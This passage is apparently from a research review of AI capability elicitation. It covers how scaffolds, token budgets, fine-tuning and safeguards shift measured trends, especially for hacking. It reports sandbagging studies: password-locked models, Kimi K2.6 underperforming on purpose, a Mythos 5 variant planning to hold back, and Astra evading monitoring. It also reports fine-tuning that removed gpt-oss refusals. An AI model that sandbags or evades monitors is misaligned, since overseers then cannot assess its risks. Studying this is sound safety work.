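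Still, a tester who ran one scaffold release this month and another next month could see the same model's score rise or fall by several points. Ben Sghaier and colleagues note that users who get worse results after a scaffold update usually blame the model. This is the reverse of a false jump, because users see a decline in the model when the fault is in the scaffold.

Letting an AI system search for a better scaffold doesn't guarantee a better result. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, a program that improves scaffolds over many generations, with a method that generates scaffolds at random and keeps the best. After repeated testing, ShinkaEvolve had a 49% chance of beating the random method. With every method, accuracy was more than 10% lower on fresh problems than on the problems used to choose the scaffold. The best of many scores is often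 partly due to luck, so a gain measured on the problems that guided the search will usually shrink on other problems.

### Why the results differ

Many of the large gains came from repairing a poor baseline. GPT-4o improved when Turtayev and colleagues stopped cutting off the results of its actions. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, changing the wording of one request made a difference of over 40 points. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that rewrites its own scaffold while the model stays fixed. The agent found faults such as the scaffold's failure to report whether a command had worked. Repairs like these can raise a score a lot, but each helps only once, so a tester who starts with a working scaffold has fewer left to make.

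Developers also now do much of the elicitation during training. In 2022 someone had to ask a model to reason step by step, but today's reasoning models do it by default. In METR's 2024 experiment, OpenAI's post-training raised the success rate by about three times as many points as METR's later work did. So if a developer tests a model before this training is complete, the score may fall far short of what the released model can do. For this reason, METR recommends fine-tuning a model to follow instructions and act as a basic agent before evaluating it for danger.

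That training helps most on tasks like the ones the developer had in mind. METR's tasks were mostly coding, computer administration and answering questions, which are common commercial uses of AI. METR warned that dangerous abilities might be further from what OpenAI had optimised for, and so leave more room for easy gains. Hacking may have been one such ability. Turtayev and colleagues cite 2024 work in which Project Zero, Google's team of security researchers, used a better scaffold on hacking tests published by Meta. Scores rose from 5% to 100% on one kind of software flaw and from 24% to 76% on another. A single-purpose system, such as the one the company AISLE uses to find software flaws, can also supply tools and procedures that a general scaffold lacks.

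No experiment has yet measured these effects separately. Doing so would require testing the same model before and after agent training, in poor and good scaffolds, and on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. METR's 2024 experiment did part of this, but it used few tasks that tested dangerous skills.

It is also unclear whether small gains from recent scaffolds mean that a model has little untapped ability. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) reports that a coding agent gains less from each additional round of revising its work. But it suggests that a redesigned scaffold, with new tools or a different way of dividing up the task, could let the same model solve problems that no amount of revision would. No one has yet run the experiment it proposes to test this. Until someone runs that experiment or a similar one, the results from METR and from Qwen Code show only that the particular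 scaffolds tested added little.

A new general-purpose scaffold is unlikely to cause a large false jump on ordinary programming tasks for a current model that a leading developer has trained as a coding agent. A specialised scaffold for a dangerous skill that the developer has neglected, or a much larger token budget, could still cause one.

### Weak elicitation in academic papers

Much of the published research on AI starts from weaker baselines than METR's. Gringras and Salahshoor audited 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education and science. They rated the models on an index that combines many tests and gives GPT-5 a score of 150. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind the best one publicly available when that paper's researchers ran their tests. That gap is about a third larger than the one between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and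 it was growing by about 4 points a year.

The exact figure is uncertain because most papers don't say when they ran their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the dates. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and used a model on the index, the median shortfall was only 3.52 points. The index also reflects which model the researchers chose, not how well they elicited it. There is less evidence about elicitation because papers often leave out the settings. Only 2.2% of abstracts about reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on, yet by the audit's estimate about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

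Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how small shortfalls could compound. If nine aspects of a test, such as the prompt, tools and scaffold, each let a model show 95% of its ability, the model would show 63% of its ability overall (0.95^9). At 90% each, it would show 39%. The calculation assumes that the nine aspects are independent, but Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that in practice one can make up for another.

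They also cite METR as having shown that elicitation matters much more than the choice of model version, which is a stronger claim than METR's 2024 experiment supports. In that experiment, OpenAI's post-training made about as much difference as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, and METR's own prompts and tools made much less.

Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any of the tests, so their audit can't show how many papers would have reached a different conclusion with a newer model or better elicitation. But it does show how easily the literature could give a false picture of progress. Suppose one paper tests an old model without tools and reports that AI fails at diagnosis. A year later, another tests a current model with reasoning and web search and reports that AI succeeds. A reader might conclude that AI had improved greatly within the year. If neither paper reports its settings, the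 reader can't tell how much of the improvement came from the newer model.

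## How does the computing budget of a test change the measured trend?

METR found that changing the scaffold barely affected recent models' time horizons on software tasks. On hacking tasks, the token budget can affect them a lot. When AISI allowed 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million, the best models' estimated time horizon rose from about 2 hours to about 14, and the trend over the past year became about 60% steeper. Someone who didn't know the budget had changed could mistake the difference for a year of progress.

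### Reading a capability curve

Testers can draw a capability curve without running a separate test at every budget. McFadyen and colleagues let each attempt run up to a high cap and recorded how many tokens the model had used when it first gave a correct answer. The score at a budget of *t* tokens is then:

score(*t*) = (attempts that first succeeded within *t* tokens) / (all attempts)

Suppose a model makes five attempts at a task. Four succeed, after 1, 2, 8 and 30 million tokens, and one never does. The score is 40% with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, 60% with 10 million and 80% with 50 million. A tester who stopped at 2.5 million would report 40%, and readers couldn't tell from that score alone that two of the three failed attempts would have succeeded with more tokens. A score measured while it is still rising with the budget is therefore a lower bound.

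A flat curve is better evidence that the model has reached its limit, but McFadyen and colleagues warn that a cap on the number of turns, a timeout or poor handling of the model's memory can flatten it too. It also matters why the curve flattened. On AISI's simulated network attack, "The Last Ones", the curves of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview both levelled off before 100 million tokens, but Sonnet 4.5 seems to have got stuck early, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the attack.

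AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Going from 25 to 50 million tokens therefore helped about as much as going from 2.5 to 5 million, but used ten times as many extra tokens. A curve like this can look almost flat on a linear scale while still rising steadily on a logarithmic one.

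Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues explain the pattern in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* by looking at single tasks. A model tends to need a similar number of tokens each time it succeeds at a given task. As the budget grows, it passes the amount needed for one task after another, so the average success rate rises smoothly. This also explains why several short attempts can't always replace a long one. If a task takes about 20 million tokens, ten attempts of 2 million each will probably all fail.

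### Why the longest tasks run out of tokens first

AISI compared how long tasks take people with how many tokens AI agents need for them. It used 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own hacking tasks. For each task, it took the successful run that used the fewest tokens, whichever model produced it. The number of tokens grew roughly as *T*^*b*, where *T* is the human time and *b* is between 0.7 and 1.0. An eight-hour task would therefore need about four to eight times as many tokens as a one-hour task. Because AISI chose the runs with the fewest tokens, inefficient token use probably doesn't explain the pattern.

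AISI also offers a rule of thumb that a one-minute task needs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. That is a steeper increase than its own fitted exponents imply, since under those an hour-long task would need at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, so the rule is best read as a loose guide. Individual tasks also vary a lot around the trend, which AISI has checked only for hacking and software.

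A fixed budget may be more than enough for a ten-minute task but stop a model partway through a ten-hour one. Models solved about 8% of AISI's hacking tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Some software tasks need far more. In MirrorCode, a test from the research organisation Epoch AI, models rebuild existing programs from scratch. One recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models couldn't, on work that would have taken an engineer weeks.

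A fixed computing budget lowers the scores of strong models more than those of weak ones. Stopping a two-hour task early changes the result only for a model that has the skill to finish it. The elicitation gap therefore widens as models improve.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why AI systems now use more computing power per task. A model may use more to do the same task better, or it may be doing a larger task. Using more for a larger task is no more suspicious than paying a person more for eight hours' work than for one. When a 2.5-million-token cap stops a model on a ten-hour task, the reason may just be that a task that long needs more tokens.

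### Where more tokens helped and where they didn't

McFadyen and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of budgets so far, covering 12 models and seven benchmarks, although no benchmark includes every model. The main experiment tested three versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 series, released between May 2025 and March 2026. All six used the same simple scaffold on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and academic knowledge. For hacking, the researchers reused AISI's results for ten models on 71 exercises, with up to 50 million tokens, and for five models on "The Last Ones", with up to 100 million.

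In the main experiment, each model made ten attempts at every task, five with feedback on whether its answers were right and five without. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but a second model ended the attempt if the first kept giving the same answer.

The researchers then compared scores at their largest budgets with scores at the budgets published tests normally use. Where published budgets varied, they used the highest.

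| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
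| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The small gains on the two software benchmarks partly reflect large starting budgets. AISI reports that performance on software tasks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens, so a finding that more compute adds little is informative only if the starting budget is given. The averages also hide large differences between models. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving. But that benchmark had only 12 problems, and the newer models may have seen some of them in training.

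HealthBench is the clearest case where a longer run didn't help. All six models' scores levelled off within 16,000 tokens, even though the cap was more than 600 times higher. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit. A model giving medical advice has no such check. McFadyen and colleagues more cautiously suggest that their scaffold or the automated grading may also have hidden some gains.

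On the hacking exercises, by contrast, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, and three of the five models on "The Last Ones" were still improving at 100 million. The researchers counted a model as still improving if it gained at least one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens, so some of these models may have been improving slowly.

Newer models did better at large budgets mainly because they solved tasks that older ones couldn't, and solved them more consistently. On four of the six benchmarks analyzed, they also used fewer tokens for the tasks they could solve. The way a test divides its budget also mattered. Splitting the tokens for one long attempt into ten short ones, and counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath it added less than 3 points, and the three newest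 models, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, did worse with the split. A test that uses many short attempts could increasingly miss what new models can do in one long attempt.

Whether newer models also gain more from each extra token depends on the task. McFadyen and colleagues found a strong tendency on the hacking exercises, a weaker one in mathematics and command-line work, and almost none on the other benchmarks. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the AI research nonprofit MIRI, found no consistent trend in the gain per token, but it found that the largest budget models can usefully spend has grown over time. That growth alone would widen the gap under a fixed cap, because the cap would exclude more of the usable budget with each new model.

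### How the hacking trend changes at 50 million tokens

In its July 2026 study, AISI fitted two trends to the time horizons of models released in the year before the study, one with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and the other with 50 million. The trend at the larger budget was about 60% steeper. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents...* gives doubling times of 67 to 91 days with the smaller budget and 40 to 50 days with the larger one.

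The steeper trend is roughly consistent with the sevenfold difference in horizons. At 79 days per doubling, the middle of the range for the smaller budget, the horizon doubles about 4.6 times a year. On a trend 60% steeper, it doubles about 7.4 times. The extra 2.8 doublings multiply the horizon by about seven, which matches the present difference between 2 hours and 14 hours. So the two fitted lines would have met about a year earlier, when the extra tokens would hardly have changed the best model's horizon.

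The March study partly supports this. AISI ran it with Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, on models released before and during November 2025. They found that earlier evaluators had some reason to use small budgets, since many older models lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes, and extra tokens mostly added cost. Recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. But the older models in the study also gained substantially from larger budgets, so the two lines probably didn't meet as neatly as the calculation implies.

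The 60% figure can't be directly combined with AISI's better-known doubling time of 4.7 months because the two cover different periods. AISI estimated the doubling time in February 2026 from models released since late 2024. The 60% figure covers a later, shorter period that includes the unusually strong models of April 2026. Dividing 4.7 by 1.6 gives 2.9 months, but that wouldn't be the doubling time for either period.

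The 14-hour horizon is also much less certain than the 2-hour one. When AISI published its 4.7-month estimate, only six of its tasks would have taken an expert eight hours or more, and the longest took 12. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation beyond the longest task it tested. AISI had also written that success rates without the small cap were too high for it to calculate time horizons. Its July study used a statistical fit that limits extreme estimates, which makes a calculation possible but doesn't make up for the lack of long tasks.

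Results at small budgets may also understate what models can do. If a long run is simply stopped at 2.5 million tokens, the model hasn't planned for that limit. A model that knows its budget is small might skip some checks or try the likeliest approach first. In a comment on the Redwood essay, Ryan Greenblatt makes this point about similar curves from METR, which he thinks probably understate what a model could achieve at a low cost. AISI's July study also appears to have estimated horizons by cutting runs off at different budgets. If so, the best models might reach a horizon of more than 2 hours on a small budget they had planned for, and the larger budget would then increase the horizon less than sevenfold.

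Independent results still suggest that the effect is large. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by the safety research firm Lyptus Research that used 291 hacking tasks and ten professional security experts. Raising the budget from 2 million to 10 million tokens increased the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. Lyptus measured the horizon at 50% success and AISI at 80%, so the lengths aren't directly comparable, but the relative increase is similar given the size of the budget change.

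The finding may not apply to every kind of work. When METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens, the model's software time horizon barely changed, and AISI cites METR's results as a reason for caution in applying the finding outside hacking.

A small budget can still show which model is ahead. Jorgensen and colleagues found that 20 runs stopped at 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart, although the full test used 107 tasks with up to 50 million tokens per run. They also found it hard to predict which new tasks each generation would solve. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, two leading open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) had the same closest closed-model matches at budgets of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens. However, the gap between models in hours of human work may change with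 the budget.

### What an unannounced budget change would look like

Suppose an evaluator has published horizons at 2.5 million tokens for two years. In July 2026 the best model stands at 2 hours. The evaluator then moves to 50 million tokens, doesn't mention it, and publishes a horizon of 14 hours. The number of doublings is log2(14/2), or about 2.8. At 4.7 months per doubling, this equals:

2.8 × 4.7 ≈ 13 months of progress

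Readers who had extended the old trend would have expected a 14-hour horizon in about August 2027, so the model would seem to them to have arrived a year early.

The 13-month figure depends on the trend used to convert the jump into months of progress. When AISI left out one model at a time, its estimated doubling time ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months, which gives a figure between 11.5 and 14 months. With the faster doubling times that The Decoder reports for the past year, the same jump would equal only six to eight months, because faster progress covers it in less time.

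The same conversion works for the other published examples:

| Result | Budget change | Horizon change | Doublings | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, best models | 2.5 to 50 million | 2 to 14 hours | 2.8 | 13 months |
| AISI, one recent model | 2.5 to 50 million | 40 minutes to 4 hours | 2.6 | 12 months |
| Lyptus Research, GPT-5.3 Codex | 2 to 10 million | 3.1 to 10.5 hours | 1.8 | 10 months |

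The last row uses Lyptus's own doubling time of 5.7 months, and the others use AISI's 4.7.

A gradual increase in the budget is harder to notice. If the sevenfold gain is spread evenly over the 4.3 doublings between 2.5 and 50 million tokens, each doubling of the budget adds about 0.65 doublings to the horizon, or three months of progress. If the horizon would double every 4.7 months at a fixed budget, an evaluator who doubles the budget once a year to keep up with common practice would measure a doubling time of about 3.7 months.

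Budgets do change like this in practice. Epoch AI raised its limit on FrontierMath from 100,000 tokens per problem in early 2025 to a million by November. It stated both limits, so a careful reader could account for the change. But when McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that reported results on the benchmarks they studied, including developers' own reports and public leaderboards, 42 gave no token limit.

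### Do large budgets make models look too dangerous?

One reason to doubt the high scores is that testers often tell the model when an answer is right. McFadyen and colleagues separate this effect on five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, the larger budget added 11.9 points with feedback and 11.4 without it, so feedback hardly mattered. On Humanity's Last Exam, it added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. About half of the 15.5-point gain therefore depended on feedback that someone asking the model a new question wouldn't have.

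The scoring was somewhat generous even in the runs without feedback, because a model got credit for a correct answer that it later replaced with a wrong one. Counting only the first or last answer lowered success rates on most benchmarks, but the researchers report that their findings about larger budgets still held.

The comparison isn't available for hacking, since AISI always told the models whether they had completed the task. That is fairly realistic, because an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked. The tests are less realistic in that failed attempts use up tokens but have no other consequences. AISI's simulated networks have no defenders watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. On a well-guarded network, a model that spends 100 million tokens trying one approach after another would have more chances to be caught.

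Cost is a weaker reason for doubt. In the March study, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. AISI later estimated that a full run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Ten such runs would probably cost less than hiring a human expert for the 20 hours they would need to complete "The Last Ones". Testing is expensive mainly because evaluators must repeat many tasks many times, whereas an attacker may need only one success.

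These are prices per attempt, and most attempts may fail. Irregular recommends counting the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If an $85 attempt works three times in ten, each success costs about $280. The March study found that this figure first falls as the budget grows, because more runs succeed, and then rises as the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues that the cost matters most for attackers with little money who go after many targets and don't need to succeed every time. A few hundred dollars would make no difference to a government attacking one valuable network.

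Cheaper models widen access, but they don't yet give poor attackers everything that rich ones have. AISI estimated that the same 100-million-token run would cost $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far as the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the same number of tokens. MIRI estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computing power needs roughly 25 times as much at run time to reach the same score, and that the models trained with the most computing power score highest at every budget.

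Extra time also has limits for strong models. In *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a test of codebreaking, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 solved 42 of the 49 first-tier tasks with two hours per task and 47 with sixteen. The paper concludes that the model used the extra hours to build and run its attacks, and that they didn't give it new codebreaking ability. It also broke more full-strength encryption schemes, but mostly by exploiting mistakes in how they were programmed. This matters for forecasts because a larger budget can let a model finish work it already knows how to do, and once it has enough time for that, there may be little left to uncover.

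The steeper average trend also doesn't apply to every skill. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. If a threat model depends on one skill, such as reverse engineering a program, models could therefore improve more slowly on that skill than on average, or even get worse at it. A tester with only a few tasks for that skill would struggle to tell a real decline from chance.

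## Can fine-tuning uncover ability that testers missed?

Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that a better prompt or a larger token budget would not. In some experiments, a single correct example was enough. But those experiments mostly involved abilities that researchers had hidden on purpose, and someone testing for a new danger may not have a correct example to train on.

### Revealing an ability or teaching one

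In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) count a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt would get it to perform well. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the ability itself, so it can ask the model to translate like a professional but can't include a French–English dictionary. By this definition, fine-tuning reveals an ability if a reasonable prompt could also have brought it out, and teaches the ability if no such prompt exists.

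Testers can't apply the definition directly, because they can't try every prompt, but the amount of training is a clue. If training on one worked solution sharply raises a model's score on other mathematics problems, the model probably had the ability already, because one solution is too little to teach it. After thousands of examples, the training may have taught the model the ability, uncovered ability it already had, or done both.

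The danger is similar whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches it, if an attacker could do the same fine-tuning cheaply. The distinction matters more for judging whether progress is smooth, because the earlier score was too low if the model already had the ability at release, but may have been right if fine-tuning taught it.

### Password-locked models

Researchers know of few natural cases of hidden ability, and in those they can't be sure how much remains hidden. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore hid abilities deliberately. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They used the score with the password to measure how much ability there was to recover, then fine-tuned the models without using the password and measured how much came back.

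The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters. They wrote code, solved maths problems, explained mistakes in code and answered multiple-choice exam questions. On tasks with long answers, training on one good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains little information. Training on one subject usually restored performance in others too, even when each subject had its own password.

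Fine-tuning recovered less ability when the examples were poor. When the examples came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama but often remained far below their own best, no matter how many examples were used. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the evidence from a test in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on examples from an earlier Claude model. The same problem would arise if a model became better at a task than the people writing its examples. At explaining mistakes in code, the locked models remained far below their best even with good examples.

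The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers instead of showing the model how to produce them. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding but did worse in maths, where the locked model was imitating a model so weak that there was rarely a correct solution to reward.

The number of examples needed to recover an ability also depended on how it was hidden. In a toy task, very small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many as models locked afterwards. Abilities that nobody hid on purpose may be even harder to recover, because Greenblatt and colleagues trained most of their models to be good at the task before locking them.

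They also warn that the method can't estimate what a model would gain from tools, scaffolds or a fine-tuning run large enough to teach it something new. It tests whether fine-tuning can recover abilities that the right prompt would have shown, so an attacker with other methods might draw out more ability than the test finds.

### Removing a gap without detecting it

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared fine-tuning with other methods on models whose hidden ability was harder to recover. Prompting could recover it on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered it on a coding task.

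*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams over sandbagging, which means concealing an ability during a test. One team prepared five versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Two of them underperformed on some tests unless given a password. The other three did not sandbag but could have distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

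That team first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagging all three honest models as sandbaggers. With another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune, it classified two correctly.

Fine-tuning was much better at removing the underperformance than these results suggest. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. The team struggled to identify which models were sandbagging because the same training sometimes raised the honest models' scores too. This ambiguity doesn't matter when measuring danger, because the evaluator needs the higher score whatever the reason for the lower one.

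The example had to come from a test where the model was sandbagging, since training on other tests did not restore its performance. Greenblatt and colleagues had similarly found that examples from a subject they hadn't locked did little to unlock the others. An expert can probably write a correct answer to a virology question, but it would be hard to write one for an attack that no human knows how to carry out.

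Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform without being trained to. They had only ten models, including five from a practice round, and one team of testers, so they couldn't estimate how often each method would work. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports systematic changes in a model's internal computation when it sandbags, which could help researchers target attempts to recover the hidden ability.

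### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning

In August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure the gap before releasing gpt-oss, an open-weight model that it could not take back once released. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained the larger version of gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, then trained it further in biology and hacking.

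After fine-tuning, the model's scores on many biology tests rose substantially, partly because it no longer refused to answer. On one set of questions about biological threats, the version meant for release scored zero because it refused, while the fine-tuned version beat the human experts' score of about 20%. The rise overstates how much biology the model learned, but the zero was an even less accurate measure of its ability. The fine-tuned model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, despite extra training on that skill.

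Fine-tuning barely helped with hacking. Scores on professional-level exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error, and no version completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The model hadn't been refusing these tasks, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. It failed mostly because of faults such as poor time management and giving up too early, which OpenAI's earlier training had already tried to correct. METR had likewise found that it could add little to GPT-4's abilities after OpenAI's own post-training. Wallace and colleagues tried several other methods, none of which added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional-level exercise to solve 75% of them.

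In OpenAI's own tests, the fine-tuned models scored lower on average than its o3 model. In outside biology tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, they did about as well as o3. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" capability threshold in both areas. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that gpt-oss didn't reach that threshold either, even after fine-tuning.

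These fine-tuning tests give much stronger evidence than a test of the released version alone, but they don't establish the most an attacker could get from the model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their scaffolds simple, and that an attacker could try to restore biology data that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training. They also compared their fine-tuned models with rival open-weight models that they hadn't fine-tuned. That probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous, which supports their conclusion that releasing it would add little to what attackers already had.

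Tests of fine-tuned models have been uncommon. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, an essay by a former OpenAI employee, argues that only OpenAI had committed to testing versions fine-tuned for particular dangers, and that there was limited evidence it had done so. A commenter who worked on early plans for dangerous-capability tests in 2022 recalled that everyone agreed fine-tuning would become part of them, but almost three years later it still wasn't the norm.

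An easier way to deal with refusals is to adjust the score. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, an essay on one of OpenAI's 2026 models, quotes the company as saying it counts refusals as successes to get a cautious upper bound. The essay suggests that this may explain the few large rises in Astra's biology scores. If so, those rises are false jumps, because a model that refuses more often gets a higher adjusted score even if it is no more capable than its predecessor.

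### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. O'Brien warns in *Evaluation Awareness* that a model could use it to underperform on tests of dangerous abilities. By late 2026 there was good evidence that some models would do this in an experiment that gave them a reason to, but little sign that they did so in developers' actual tests.

Fine-tuning can widen an elicitation gap as well as close one. *Propensities Please* (2026) gave the model Kimi K2.6 ordinary data-analysis questions, and it never sandbagged on them. With an added note that testers would treat a high score as a sign that the model could sabotage research, it sandbagged on 43% of the questions. The researchers then fine-tuned it to believe that the test was real and that a high score would have bad consequences for it, and the rate rose to 96%.

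Real tests don't usually come with such a note, though a model may guess their purpose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a search for sandbagging in 2,440 transcripts from tests of AI research, biology and hacking. Another Claude model graded them all, and a researcher read the nine it rated most suspicious. In six of these, the tested model considered refusing but then made a proper attempt. In a seventh, it declined to use an unfair shortcut.

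The other two are more worrying. A version of Mythos 5 trained not to refuse wrote in its reasoning that it would hold back on part of a dangerous biology task. Anthropic wasn't sure this made the model's answers any worse, and it found no concerning sandbagging by the final model. None of the tests Anthropic searched was critical to its decisions about the model's risk level.

The UK's AI Security Institute also searched transcripts from its past tests and found no cases of a model reasoning about underperforming on purpose. The institute thought undetected sandbagging was unlikely but couldn't rule it out.

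A search like this works best when a model writes down what it intends to do. Anthropic found that its models don't always mention that they suspect a test, and that different ways of measuring this suspicion agreed only weakly. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra could sandbag without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. Astra was also less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning. These findings make a transcript with no signs of sandbagging less reassuring, though they don't show that Astra sandbagged in its ordinary tests.

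If newer models recognised tests more often and held back more, the elicitation gap would widen as models improved. This effect may not exist, and there is no good estimate yet of its size. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers fine-tune models on correct answers to the test questions without waiting for proof of sandbagging.

### Safeguards that lower outside scores

Safeguards measurably affected outside tests of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 is the same underlying model, with extra safeguards, as Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use. When a filter flagged a request about hacking or biology, Anthropic's apps passed it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and told the user.

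Fable 5 handled requests about building advanced AI models differently. According to the original system card, quoted by Willison (2026) in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, it would answer these requests itself but less effectively, and the safeguard would "not be visible to the user". With no refusal to count, a tester who got a poor answer could have mistaken the safeguard for a lack of ability.

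Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers still objected strongly. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden restriction on his access "appalling". Anthropic soon apologised and said it would now visibly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) gives the company's explanation. Users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one could be narrower and ready sooner, with fewer false alarms. Anthropic said that choosing the hidden safeguard had been "the wrong tradeoff". The hidden limits were so narrow and short-lived that they probably distorted few published scores.

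The visible safeguards had a larger measured effect. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports two scores that the testing company Vals AI gave Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Neither score shows what the underlying model can do, because the first partly measures Opus 4.8 and the second partly measures the filter. On Vals AI's overall index, which covers many kinds of work, the two scoring methods differed by only 0.22 points.

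Even a visible safeguard can be easy to miss. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, recorded the switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log, not in the answer. Testers who didn't check the log could have attributed Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5.

Anthropic later withdrew Fable 5 and re-released it with a new filter for hacking requests. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the model's score on a software engineering test then fell by about 10 points, to 54.8%. Nearly all the loss was in debugging, where the score dropped from 69.67% to 50.33%. The model's score on a separate test of professional work barely changed, from 43.6% to 43.3%. Mercor, which runs the tests, attributes the drop to the new filter sending more harmless coding requests to Opus 4.8. If that is right, a more precise filter could raise the software score by about 10 points without any improvement in the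 model.

Outsiders can't solve this problem by fine-tuning, because the filter acts before a request reaches the model. They need access to a version without the filter. Anthropic gives some outside evaluators versions without the usual safety training, but most independent testers had only the public version.

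## Was the leap in hacking ability in April 2026 real?

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from general release because of its hacking skills. About 50 organisations got access through Project Glasswing, which offered up to $100 million in usage credits for finding flaws in important software. Sceptics replied that older and cheaper models could do much the same with a good system around them. If they were right, the leap was largely a false jump.

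People in this dispute often conflate two skills. Discovery is finding a flaw in a program, and exploitation is building an attack that uses the flaw, for example to run the attacker's code on someone else's computer. An attacker needs both skills, but a defender can fix a flaw without exploiting it.

### What Anthropic claimed

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) claim a leap in both skills. To test discovery, they gave the model a copy of a program that was cut off from the internet and asked it to find a security flaw. Many copies of the model worked in parallel on different files, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

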